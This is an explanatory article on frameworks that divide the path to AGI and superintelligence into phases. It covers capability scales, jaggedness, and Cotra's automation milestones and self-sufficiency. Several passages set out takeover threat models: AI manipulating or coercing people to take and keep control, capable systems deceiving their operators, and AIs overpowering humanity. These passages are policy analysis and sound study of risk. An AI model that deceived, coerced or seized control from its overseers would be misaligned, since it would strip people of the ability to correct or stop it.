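# Phases of the transition to AGI and superintelligence

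## Why divide the path to superintelligence into phases?

Many of the largest AI companies aim to build systems that match people at most mental work, and many researchers expect far more capable systems to follow. A phase framework divides the time between present-day AI and those later systems into phases, each dominated by a particular set of risks and tasks. A milestone, which may be an event or a new ability, marks the boundary between phases. Researchers, companies and campaign groups have proposed many such frameworks, which differ in how many phases they include, where the boundaries fall and what work belongs to each phase, though some of these differences are only in wording.

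### The basic terms

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as a typical person in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start, since existing models already are and lack only breadth. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and closely related concepts. A system could meet one definition but not another. For instance, it might do most economically valuable work well but never pursue a goal of its own choosing.

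Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set a stricter test, in which a superintelligence must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and must finish in a tenth of the time or less. They limit the experts to the technology of 2010 because the experts could otherwise build a superintelligence and hand it the problem. Systems that are superhuman in only one field, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo, do not meet either definition.

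Transformative AI differs from the other concepts in being defined by AI's effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy defined it in 2016 as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could qualify by doing, unaided, all the work of the scientists behind an epoch-making technology, or by doing, at a similar cost to human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Neither requires the full range of human abilities, so AI could be transformative without being AGI. The bar is still very high. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the change that followed the industrial revolution was far larger than those that followed the Black Death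 and the two world wars.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody can check its work. Some definitions, including the one in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), also require the system's goals to match human values or interests in general. The difference matters when interests conflict, since a system that follows its developer's intentions may refuse what its user wants.

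An intelligence explosion is very fast progress that results when AI improves AI and each round of improvement speeds up the next. The argument for expecting one comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good concluded that people would never need to invent anything else after the first ultraintelligent machine, as long as it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

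Good's argument gives a reason to expect a feedback loop, but it does not settle how fast the loop would run. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* shaped much of the later debate, put the question as a ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to improve the system further. AI that does AI research increases optimisation power, but if recalcitrance rises just as quickly, progress stays steady and there is no intelligence explosion. Genewein and colleagues add that even fully automated research would need time, energy and money to run experiments and train new models.

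Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom called it slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Its length depends on how one defines the start and the end. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, observes that the people who expect AGI soonest tend to mean a less capable system by the term. Measuring from that earlier point makes takeoff look longer, even if the expected course of events is the same.

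### What a phase framework is for

The main reason to divide the path is that a safety measure can stop working without anybody changing it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) separates alignment from control. A perfectly aligned system stays under its developer's control, and a misaligned one might too if the safety measures around it are sufficient. Whether they are depends on how capable the system is, and researchers dispute whether any measures could be sufficient for a highly capable one. A company's policy of monitoring and restricting access might therefore be sound this year but not in two years, if its systems become more capable. This would be easy to miss in a single list of AI safety measures that didn't say which phase each one suits.

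The risks also change from phase to phase. *Four Phases of AGI*, an essay for policymakers without a technical background, associates AI below the human level with bias, disinformation and fraud. It associates human-level systems with job losses and a concentration of power in whichever company or government can double its effective workforce in a few weeks. For AI somewhat above the human level, the main risk it describes is loss of control. The earlier risks may persist (fraud presumably will), but they no longer determine where the next year of effort should go.

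Some measures would do harm in the wrong phase. The same essay sketches a plan based on the level of capability at which a misaligned system would leave humanity in desperate trouble. Under this plan, developers should build powerful systems below that level and deploy them widely for the good they can do, but build nothing above it until alignment research has advanced considerably. Wide deployment above that level could be catastrophic, while a government ban on development well below it would forfeit large benefits.

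Timing also differs between policy fields. Sarma and colleagues argue that safety and security measures should respond to what AI can do, since a dangerous capability can matter before many people use it. Labour and education policy can follow observed changes in the economy, which leave more time to watch and adjust. A government therefore has no single date on which to respond to AGI, and it would make little sense to wait for job losses before securing a model that helps its users build weapons.

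Phases also help people notice when they are talking about different things. Sarma and colleagues describe a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the first is predicting when a system will exist and the second when it will change the economy.

The case for dividing the path into phases depends on there being large differences between them. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks of AI expect no takeoff, and think AI that automates science would speed research up modestly or just keep it going at its old pace. Someone who believes that has much less use for a phase framework, and could reasonably see the boundaries as arbitrary divisions of a gradual change.

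### Four kinds of boundary

Frameworks separate the phases by what AI can do, what it can do without people, who would win a conflict between people and AI, or what people have decided or secured.

Capability boundaries, including AGI and superintelligence as defined above, compare AI with human performance. The named capability scales subdivide the range between those two. These boundaries are useful because researchers can test for capability, at least up to the level of human experts. But AI improves unevenly. A system may excel at one task and fail at a similar one, so no single level on the scale describes it. Genewein and colleagues treat intelligence as a continuum and decline to set an exact threshold for AGI. *Four Phases of AGI* likewise describes its phases as blurry bands of unequal width, and suggests that the band of human-level AI may be as narrow as visible light is within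 the electromagnetic spectrum.

One draws an automation boundary by asking what would happen if the people left. In a 2026 post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra applies this test to whole sectors of the economy. Removing every farm worker would cut output by 100 per cent, despite the tractors and combine harvesters, while removing the machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90 per cent. The losses add up to far more than 100 per cent because farming depends on both people and machines, so one can tell very little from the share of the work that machines do about whether they could do it all without people. Automation boundaries include milestones in the automation of AI research, meaning the point at which AI systems do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems.

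*Four Phases of AGI* defines its last boundary by who would win a struggle between humanity and AI. Humanity would defeat systems below human level and probably those at human level. The odds would be about even against moderately superhuman systems, and humanity would lose to superintelligence. This boundary is the closest to what most people fear, but nobody can measure it directly without an actual conflict. It also depends on human defenses, so better computer security or better methods of control would move it further off even if AI itself stayed the same.

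Plan boundaries depend on what people decide and do. A phase might end when states sign an agreement, when a developer finishes a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use), or when a pause (a deliberate halt at a given level of capability) begins. Staged plans for alignment and governance use such boundaries, often together with a capability level that triggers the plan.

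The four can diverge widely. At a hypothetical company that develops battery materials, an AI system writes nearly all of the code and handles most other desk work about as well as a typical employee. But it cannot run the laboratory, where people mix the samples, repair the furnaces and carry things between benches.

Judged by capability, the company has entered the AGI phase, since its system does most cognitive tasks at the level of a typical person. Judged by automation, it is still near the start, because battery research would stop the same afternoon if the staff went home, even if the system kept writing code. Judged by the balance of power, it is in a phase of human dominance, because people control the building, the electricity supply and the off switch, and the system cannot maintain its own hardware. Phase boundaries can also be set by a plan. Suppose the directors have promised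 not to install a stronger model until outside inspectors approve their safety measures, and the inspectors have not finished. The company is then in a holding phase, which will end when the inspectors give their approval, even if the AI system has not changed.

These answers are all correct, but they bear on different decisions. Someone planning to retrain programmers needs to know about capability, while someone worried about an intelligence explosion needs to know about automation, and specifically which work the AI system has taken over, since much AI research is done on computers without industrial equipment. Cotra therefore tracks AI research separately from AI production, by which she means the chips, factories and power plants that AI systems run on. An AI company could be far along in automating research, with its system writing all the code, choosing the experiments and interpreting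 the results, while still relying on people for all its hardware.

In an earlier post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra argues that AI might plausibly take over and keep control while it still needs people for important physical tasks, for example by manipulating or coercing them. This could happen long before AI is self-sufficient, meaning able to survive and multiply with no people alive. Cotra would therefore put alignment and control measures in place without waiting for self-sufficient AI.

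### Describing phases and prescribing them

Some frameworks describe what their makers expect to happen, and others prescribe what people should do. Sarma and colleagues' framework is descriptive and has three stages. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; then it enters widely used products and workflows; then it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. The last two stages are defined by use and effect, as transformative AI is, and don't fit neatly into any of the four kinds of boundary. In the past, the gaps between such stages have been long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same for AI, since software spreads much faster than electric motors did, and a sufficiently capable system might help to deploy itself.

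Events would prove the framework wrong as a description if AI reached the third stage before the second, or passed through all three at once. A prescription fails if it is impossible to carry out or does more harm than good. If developers ignore a plan to halt at some level of capability, that doesn't show that halting was a bad idea, but the plan had a serious defect if every developer was always going to ignore it.

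*Four Phases of AGI* stresses that society can bring phases forward, delay them or stretch them out, though readers may mistake a chart of phases for a fixed timetable. The paper's own dates assume that investment and development continue at their current pace with no outside check, which a pause would change.

Prescriptions for what to do in each phase depend on descriptions of how the phases will unfold. A plan to do the hardest safety research between AGI and superintelligence, for example, requires a usable interval between the two. In a slow takeoff on Bostrom's scale, governments would have time to react and developers could test somewhat stronger systems one step at a time, as *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* explains. A fast takeoff would leave no time for either. Some of Bostrom's critics think clock time is the wrong measure and would prefer to count the work required to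 align the systems. That is much harder to measure, but it is closer to what a planner needs to know. Six months of round-the-clock safety research by AI systems might be worth more than several years without their help if the research is reliable, but very little if nobody can tell whether it is sound.

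## Which levels of capability separate the phases?

A capability scale rates an AI system by comparing its work with human work. The rating depends on which people the system is compared with, on which tasks, and how many of those tasks it must do well. The best-known scales differ on these points, so the same system can rank near the bottom of one and near the top of another.

### Percentiles of human performance

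Engineers and regulators use numbered levels of automation to describe self-driving cars. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proposed an equivalent for AI in general, with separate ratings for performance, generality and autonomy.

Performance means how well a system does a task compared with people. Level 0 covers software with no AI in it, such as a calculator. An Emerging system (level 1) is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert system the 90th and a Virtuoso system the 99th, while a Superhuman system (level 5) outperforms everyone. From Competent upwards, the comparison includes only adults with the relevant skill, which sets a higher standard than a comparison with all adults would. Most adults cannot read a chest X-ray, for example, but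 a Competent system has to read one at least as well as the median person who can.

Generality has only two values, narrow and general. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. AlphaFold is narrow but Superhuman, because it predicts the shapes of proteins better than the world's top scientists. The ChatGPT of 2023 was general but only Emerging. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead grades generality in five steps. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, says the steps depend on how many tasks an agent has mastered and how varied those tasks are.

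A general system's level is the minimum performance it achieves over most tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics, factual accuracy and most other tasks, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. They did not settle what share of tasks counts as "most", though they expected it to be very high but below 100 per cent, since people with general intelligence have gaps too. They did not supply a test either, but they said it should use a varied set of realistic tasks that testers keep adding to, because no fixed list could cover everything a general system can do.

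Autonomy describes how people use the system. Its levels run from no AI, through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to an agent that works by itself. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people choose whether to use them. A driving instructor might want a car with manual controls even when fully self-driving cars are on sale. The risk therefore depends on autonomy as well as capability. A Virtuoso model that answers one question at a time poses different risks from the same model running a company's accounts unattended.

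### Kinds of work

OpenAI took another approach. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving*, the company drew up five levels to track its progress towards software that can outperform people. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them from a company document:

1. Chatbots, which can converse
2. Reasoners, which solve problems at a human level
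3. Agents, which can take actions
4. Innovators, which can aid in invention
5. Organizations, which can do the work of an organisation

Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, adds that a Reasoner solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate who has no tools. At the time, OpenAI executives reportedly placed the company at level 1 but close to level 2.

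These levels are easier to picture than percentiles, but they describe kinds of work rather than amounts of ability, and AI may not reach them in order. Many people without doctorates run companies, for example. An AI system might likewise do most of an organisation's routine work without inventing anything, or help to invent a drug while being too unreliable to work unsupervised for an afternoon. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, similarly objects that such scales describe progress without saying what a system must measurably do to reach the next level.

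Goldman also points out that neither AGI nor superintelligence appears on the list. This mattered commercially because, under OpenAI's structure in 2024, its board decided when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licences covered only technology from before that point. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reports that OpenAI's chief executive said in a later interview that, for each of the five levels, one could find people who would call it AGI. Altman hoped the levels would be more informative about progress than a yes-or-no judgement about whether AGI had been reached. They probably are, but a contract or law that depends on the word "AGI" still requires that judgement.

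### From one person to a research field

Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI, which matches a typical person, with Competent AGI. The two match only loosely, because a Competent system must equal the median *skilled* adult, who is far better at specialised tasks than the median person. Their superintelligence must surpass in one year what tens of thousands of experts could do in ten.

By a rough calculation, a superintelligence would have to do more in a year than 20,000 experts do in ten, which is 200,000 years of expert labour. One AGI working at a typical person's pace would do one year of ordinary labour in that time. Copying can make up much of the difference in quantity, and Genewein and colleagues allow a superintelligence to consist of millions of instances. Copying does less to make up the difference in quality. Two hundred thousand people of median ability could clear a vast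 backlog of paperwork, but they probably could not do the work of a good physics department, let alone the whole field.

*Four Phases of AGI* treats much of this interval as a separate, moderately superhuman phase. Below-human systems can do many tasks well but tend to be worse than people on average. Human-level systems can do a wide range of valuable human tasks, though not necessarily all. The moderately superhuman phase begins when AI consistently does things that no known human could have done, and lasts until AI would win a conflict with humanity. The essay gives a reason to expect a wide gap between human-level AI and superintelligence, which is that large companies and governments employ hundreds of thousands to tens of millions of people, so outcompeting a society is much harder than outcompeting one person.

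The scales line up roughly as follows. OpenAI's levels are missing because they have no fixed human comparison.

| Whom the system equals or beats at most tasks | Morris and colleagues | *Four Phases of AGI* | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unskilled person | Emerging AGI | Below-human | Below AGI |
| The median skilled adult | Competent AGI | Human-level | AGI |
| 90 per cent of skilled adults | Expert AGI | Human-level | Between AGI and superintelligence |
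| 99 per cent of skilled adults | Virtuoso AGI | Human-level or moderately superhuman | Between AGI and superintelligence |
| Every individual | Superintelligence | Moderately superhuman | Between AGI and superintelligence |
| Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Superintelligence | Moderately superhuman or superintelligent | Superintelligence |

An AI system that was better than the best human in every profession would be a superintelligence by DeepMind's 2023 scale but not by its 2026 report. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that even a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. They make no finer distinctions because their subject is how AI might get from AGI to superintelligence.

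They also consider a stricter definition, under which AI becomes superintelligent when adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. They reject this "human obsolescence" test partly because it could wrongly suggest that people would have no role left. Even if people had no useful thinking to contribute, they would still have to direct the system towards results people want.

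The conflict test in *Four Phases of AGI* measures something different from research ability. A system that outperforms a whole research field at research might still be unable to defeat armies or keep its own power stations running. Conversely, a very large number of human-level systems might together win a conflict without any of them doing anything that a clever person couldn't. The boundaries between the four phases rest on different tests, and AI might not pass those tests in the expected order.

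### Where people expect progress to stop

*Four Phases of AGI* uses its phases to explain why people who watch the same technology worry about different things. People who expect progress to stop below the human level have reason to concentrate on bias and limited misuse, but little reason to plan for a catastrophe. Those who expect a plateau at the human level may see job losses as the worst case. The essay suggests that many policymakers without a technical background imagine progress stopping there.

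If AI instead becomes moderately superhuman and then stops, one can compare it to a large corporation, which is more powerful than any individual but can still be regulated. According to the essay, few people hold this view. Those who expect AI to reach superintelligence conclude that deploying it safely requires solving alignment first, and many fear this won't happen in time.

This explains fairly well what each group feels justified in ignoring, but it predicts their fears less well. The essay attributes much of techno-optimists' hope to superintelligence, which might cure nearly all diseases and supply plentiful clean energy. Optimists and pessimists can therefore expect the same capabilities and disagree only about alignment.

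The levels also differ in the risks they are expected to bring. Morris and colleagues expect risks below the Expert level to come mostly from what people do with AI, and expect large-scale job displacement at the Expert level. They associate extreme risks with both Virtuoso AGI and superintelligence, since a system that outperforms its operators at a broad range of tasks might deceive them. A Virtuoso system is still within the range of human talent, so on this view people could lose control of AI even if it never surpasses the best humans.

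### The objection from unevenness

All these scales face the objection that real systems are uneven, or "jagged", as researchers usually put it. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, give an example with two tests of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a hard mathematics competition the model scored 13.2, against a mean of 6.24 for the human contestants. On a set of visual puzzles it solved 41 per cent, against a human average of 64.2 per cent. To compare the two, they subtract the human mean from each score and divide by the human standard deviation:

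mathematics: (13.2 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5 = 1.99

visual puzzles: (41 − 64.2) ÷ 22.8 = −1.02

The model was thus in about the top 3 per cent of contestants at mathematics but in about the bottom 16 per cent of people at the puzzles, so neither "above human level" nor "below human level" describes it on both.

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of such scores. A system that is equally good or equally bad at everything, relative to people, has an index of zero. The researchers cap how far above or below the human mean any result can count, so that one extreme score doesn't dominate the index. Gemini 2.5 Pro's index on these two tests was 1.50, and its successor's was 0.91, mainly because the successor solved 75 per cent of the puzzles. Two tests are far too few to characterise a model, and the researchers offer the figures only as an illustration.

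People often cannot tell in advance which tasks AI will do poorly. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. This unevenness also adds to disagreement about how capable AI is. *On Jaggedness* (2026) observes that some people judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst.

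A reader's comment on *Four Phases of AGI* takes the objection further by comparing "human-level" to the direction "towards my house", which is clear from two miles away but useless inside the house. The term may have been a good description while AI was far from human level, but people close to that level need to talk about memory, planning, learning and creativity separately. Another commenter replies that safety planners could define the phases by how much a system can change the world, whatever mix of skills it uses. That would fit the conflict boundary, though this commenter concedes that nobody has a particularly good way to measure that ability.

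Morris, Altman and colleagues defend the levels by treating each one as a floor. A "Competent AGI" is at least Competent at nearly everything and may be far better at some things. They accept that the floor alone is not a sufficient guide, because highly uneven systems might transform society before their floor reaches AGI. This probably would not happen while the floor is still at the Emerging level, since most important work requires some minimum of memory and planning.

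The researchers also suggest that unevenness could sometimes reduce risk. A system with serious gaps depends on people to fill them, so it may complement human workers instead of replacing them, and it may be less able to carry out a long plan against its operators' wishes. They call for experiments to test these hypotheses.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a profile of many abilities instead of a single level. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Testers would give a system private tasks for each faculty, give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and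 calculate what share of those adults the system beats.

Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median on any of the ten faculties to struggle with at least some real-world work. A system above the median on all ten should do well in many settings, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anybody in the sample. This rule is stricter than "most tasks" because a system can fail it through one serious weakness, but it compares systems with ordinary adults rather than people with the relevant skill. Many of the faculties still lack good tests, notably learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition.

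Averaging over many tasks, by contrast, gives a single number. Genewein and colleagues take inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score, which defines intelligence as average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones. Nobody can test a system on every computable task, and they do not use the score literally. They leave the thresholds inexact because AGI and superintelligence would lie far apart on such a measure. But in any average, strengths can offset weaknesses. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* points out that a model can be very good on average and still be hard to use productively if its users cannot tell where it is reliable.

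Chojecki reduces this problem by scoring systems on ten axes and combining the scores with a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them. With two equally weighted scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5 but the geometric mean is 0.3. A zero on any axis makes the combined score zero.

Unevenness may be temporary. Mineault (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, attributes it to brain functions that shape human behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so AI systems learn them poorly from ordinary training data. If this is correct, training on the right data might fill many of the gaps. Morris, Altman and colleagues expect unevenness to last but accept that a sufficiently advanced system might fix its own weaknesses.

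Some disagreements would remain even if systems' abilities were more even across tasks. Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that rival definitions measure different things. The Levels of AGI measure performance. François Chollet, who created the visual puzzles mentioned above, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By his definition, a system that did every known task superbly after enormous training could still score badly.

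### One system on three scales

Suppose that testers compare a hypothetical AI system with skilled adults on ten equally important tasks.

| Task | Percentile among skilled adults |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 99 |
| Programming | 98 |
| Translation | 97 |
| Legal research | 95 |
| Medical diagnosis | 92 |
| Essay writing | 80 |
| Project planning | 60 |
| Reading diagrams | 45 |
| Learning an unfamiliar job | 20 |
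| Remembering last month's work | 5 |

The system can also operate a computer by itself, and it has helped chemists to invent a new adhesive.

The system's rating on the Levels of AGI scale depends on what "most tasks" means. If seven tasks out of ten are enough, the weakest task that counts is project planning, at the 60th percentile. The system is then Competent, and it would also meet the standard for AGI in *From AGI to ASI*. If nine out of ten are required, learning an unfamiliar job also counts, and the system is only Emerging. The lower rating is closer to what Morris and colleagues intended, because they expected the required share of tasks to be very high and regarded the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality.

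On OpenAI's scale the system is at level 4. It reasons, acts and has helped with an invention, but it could hardly do the work of an organisation, as level 5 requires, because it forgets what it did last month. In *Four Phases of AGI* it is human-level, because it does a wide range of valuable work and its average percentile is 69. The geometric mean of its percentiles is 53. If its memory fell from the 5th percentile to the 1st, the ordinary average would barely change, but the geometric mean would drop to 45.

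If the next version reaches the 60th percentile on the three weakest tasks, it is Competent however one counts. With a better memory, it might also begin to do an organisation's work, but *Four Phases of AGI* would still class it as human-level.

If the developers instead improve only its programming ability, until it surpasses every human programmer, its place on all three scales stays the same. Yet that version might find flaws in the software of banks and power grids faster than anyone could repair them, and it might speed up AI research. Morris, Altman and colleagues therefore recommend watching an AI's strongest abilities as well as its weakest, so that governments have time to strengthen the systems most exposed to a sudden improvement.

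## Which milestones of automation separate the phases?

The boundaries between phases of automation depend on how well the work would continue without people. Ajeya Cotra's 2026 Planned Obsolescence post with the farming example defines them most precisely.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra defines three thresholds, which can apply to any sector of the economy. A sector reaches adequacy when the AIs could still produce something, however little, if all the humans were removed. It reaches parity when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the humans would. Humans may still be much better at many important subtasks at that point, but their labour as a whole matters less than the AIs' does. The sector reaches supremacy when removing the humans would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a person paired with a chess program can avoid losing to another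 program only by playing whatever move their own program chooses.

The thresholds are easier to compare if H stands for what the humans could produce alone, A for what the AIs could produce alone, and T for what they produce together:

adequacy: A > 0

parity: A > H

supremacy: A > T

The formula for parity follows from the definition. Removing the AIs causes a loss of T − H and removing the humans causes a loss of T − A, so the first loss is larger whenever A is larger than H.

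An imaginary AI company measures its progress in points gained per year on a set of benchmarks. Its human staff stays the same and would gain 8 points a year without AI.

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans and AIs together (T) | 10 | 20 | 80 | 400 |
| Humans alone (H) | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| AIs alone (A) | 0 | 2 | 64 | 420 |
| Loss from removing the humans | 100% | 90% | 20% | −5% (a gain) |
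| Loss from removing the AIs | 20% | 60% | 90% | 98% |

The company has not reached adequacy in year 1, but it has by year 3. It is past parity by year 5 and has reached supremacy by year 6.

As in farming, the two losses can add up to more than 100 per cent, and in year 3 they add up to 150. The humans could have made 8 of the 20 points alone, and the AIs 2. The other 10 require both, so removing either side loses those as well. In general, the two losses add up to 100 per cent plus the share of output that depends on the combination. In year 6 they add up to only 93 per cent, because the people now get in the way.

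In year 5 the company also meets Cotra's earlier standard for "full automation" of AI research, which is that the leading company's progress would slow by less than 25 per cent if it fired all its technical staff. Cotra admits that the figure is arbitrary and places this standard somewhat beyond parity. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, defining the milestone differently can easily double or triple the median forecast.

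Adequacy could pass without anyone noticing. To detect it in year 3, the company would have to stop all its researchers from working and lose 90 per cent of its progress during the test. No company would hand its research over to AI systems that were only barely able to do it. When Cotra wrote the post, she thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy, and that teams of AI agents working alone would get stuck within weeks. But she was not sure, because tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might push the frontier forward a little over some years.

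80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork on their own. These small trials test whether AI can manage a business, but not whether it can run one without people. The café relies on human staff and would close if all the humans left.

### Six milestones for AI itself

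Cotra expects AI research and AI production (the chips, factories and power plants) to determine how fast the rest of the economy changes, and defines three milestones for each, six in total.

She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years of the post, and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. At parity, the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands, so she expects supremacy within one more year. She argues that the resulting AIs could learn new skills, including how to operate robots and run a mine, from far less data than present systems need. Reaching adequacy, parity and supremacy in production would then depend mainly on deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

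The order of the six milestones depends on that argument. If skill with physical objects required decades of practice in real factories, AI research could pass the supremacy milestone long before production caught up. Humanoid robots provide little evidence on this question so far. Their sales are growing quickly from a very low base, but according to the research group Epoch AI, most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work, and most buyers want them for research or marketing.

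Supremacy in AI production is the most extreme of the six milestones. Cotra thinks it would require such broad physical and scientific skill that people could no longer contribute to any goal with a measurable physical result, such as mining ore or launching a spacecraft. By then, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to. At this point, the automation milestone coincides with the phase boundary that *Four Phases of AGI* defines by who would win a conflict.

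### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes self-sufficiency as a further milestone. An AI population, together with its chips, robots and power supply, is self-sufficient if it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first the AIs might fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips, and construct buildings and power stations, while repairing whatever broke. Over longer periods they would have to find new materials as the old ones ran short, and perhaps protect themselves against solar storms.

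This is somewhat stricter than adequacy in AI production. If automated factories could make 1,000 chips a year while 5,000 wore out, production would be adequate, but the AI population would still die out.

Cotra prefers this milestone to "AGI" partly because people interpret phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" very differently. Some commentators thought that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was already AGI or nearly so. Cotra disagreed, partly because the model could not yet run a profitable vending machine, but did not find the dispute very interesting. Few people would claim that today's AI could outlive humanity, so the milestone reveals disagreements that the vaguer term hides. It also bears directly on the risk that concerns Cotra most, because AIs that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon stop running.

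Self-sufficiency, unlike a capability level, depends on what people have built and where they have put AI to work. A model might be able to maintain a power grid through robots, but if the robots don't exist and human crews still do that work, the AI population is not self-sufficient. Cotra considers it an advantage that the milestone depends on what has been built and deployed. She expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own operations as fast as they can, with a delay of at most a couple of years, and thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

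In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots, differ by decades on when to expect AI to be self-sufficient. Lee's doubts are mostly about hardware and know-how. He argues that a robot that needs a new elbow motor every week can't replace a human body, which can work for decades and heals its own cuts. He also thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving only the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that work long before AI would have to do it alone, because doing so is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error.

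Clara Collier, who interviewed them, pointed out that it is hard to say where AI production stops and the rest of the economy starts, because chip factories depend on mines, shipping and thousands of minor suppliers. This difficulty affects all the production milestones. Cotra answers that general-purpose robots would do the many small jobs that nobody has a reason to automate one by one.

Cotra grants that self-sufficiency would come late, and that weaker versions may be more useful to policymakers. For example, one could ask how many people a given AI population would still need, and whether they would have to be experts or could follow instructions through an earpiece. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand people could support millions of robots. Lee thinks the number would be far higher, because even if robots did 99 per cent of every job, someone would have to be present in each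 mine and crawl space to do the rest.

### The milestones of AI 2027 and its successor

AI 2027 is a 2025 scenario in which a fictional company's AI systems gradually take over its research. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the scenario's four milestones and estimates how much each would speed up progress in AI software. A speed-up of 5 means that one week with AI brings as much progress as five weeks without post-2024 AI, on roughly the same computing power. The last column of the table is calculated from the speed-up. For example, a company that moves five times as fast with AI would lose four-fifths of its pace without it.

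| Milestone | What the system must do | Speed-up | Loss from removing the AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Do the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, with 30 agents for every human researcher, on 5% of the company's computing power | 5 | 80% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the whole job of the best AI researcher, with the same advantage in speed and numbers | 25 | 96% |
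| Superintelligent AI researcher | Surpass the best researcher by twice the gap between the best and the median researcher | 250 | 99.6% |
| Superintelligence | Surpass the best professional by twice the gap between the best and the median, at every cognitive task | 2,000 | 99.95% |

The first speed-up is small for so large a workforce. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding would go about 100 times faster, but the company would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next.

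These figures don't show how much the company would lose without its people, which we also need to know to place the milestones on Cotra's scale. At the superhuman coder stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland expect elite scientists to choose the experiments and direct large teams of agents. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) guesses that the first superhuman coder would also have at least the research judgement of a median researcher at a leading company, though the definition doesn't require it. If that is right, AI research would probably be past adequacy by then. It would also be past parity if the system alone could sustain more than a fifth of the pace it reaches with people. A superhuman AI researcher leaves people with little to add, so it falls at supremacy or just short of it.

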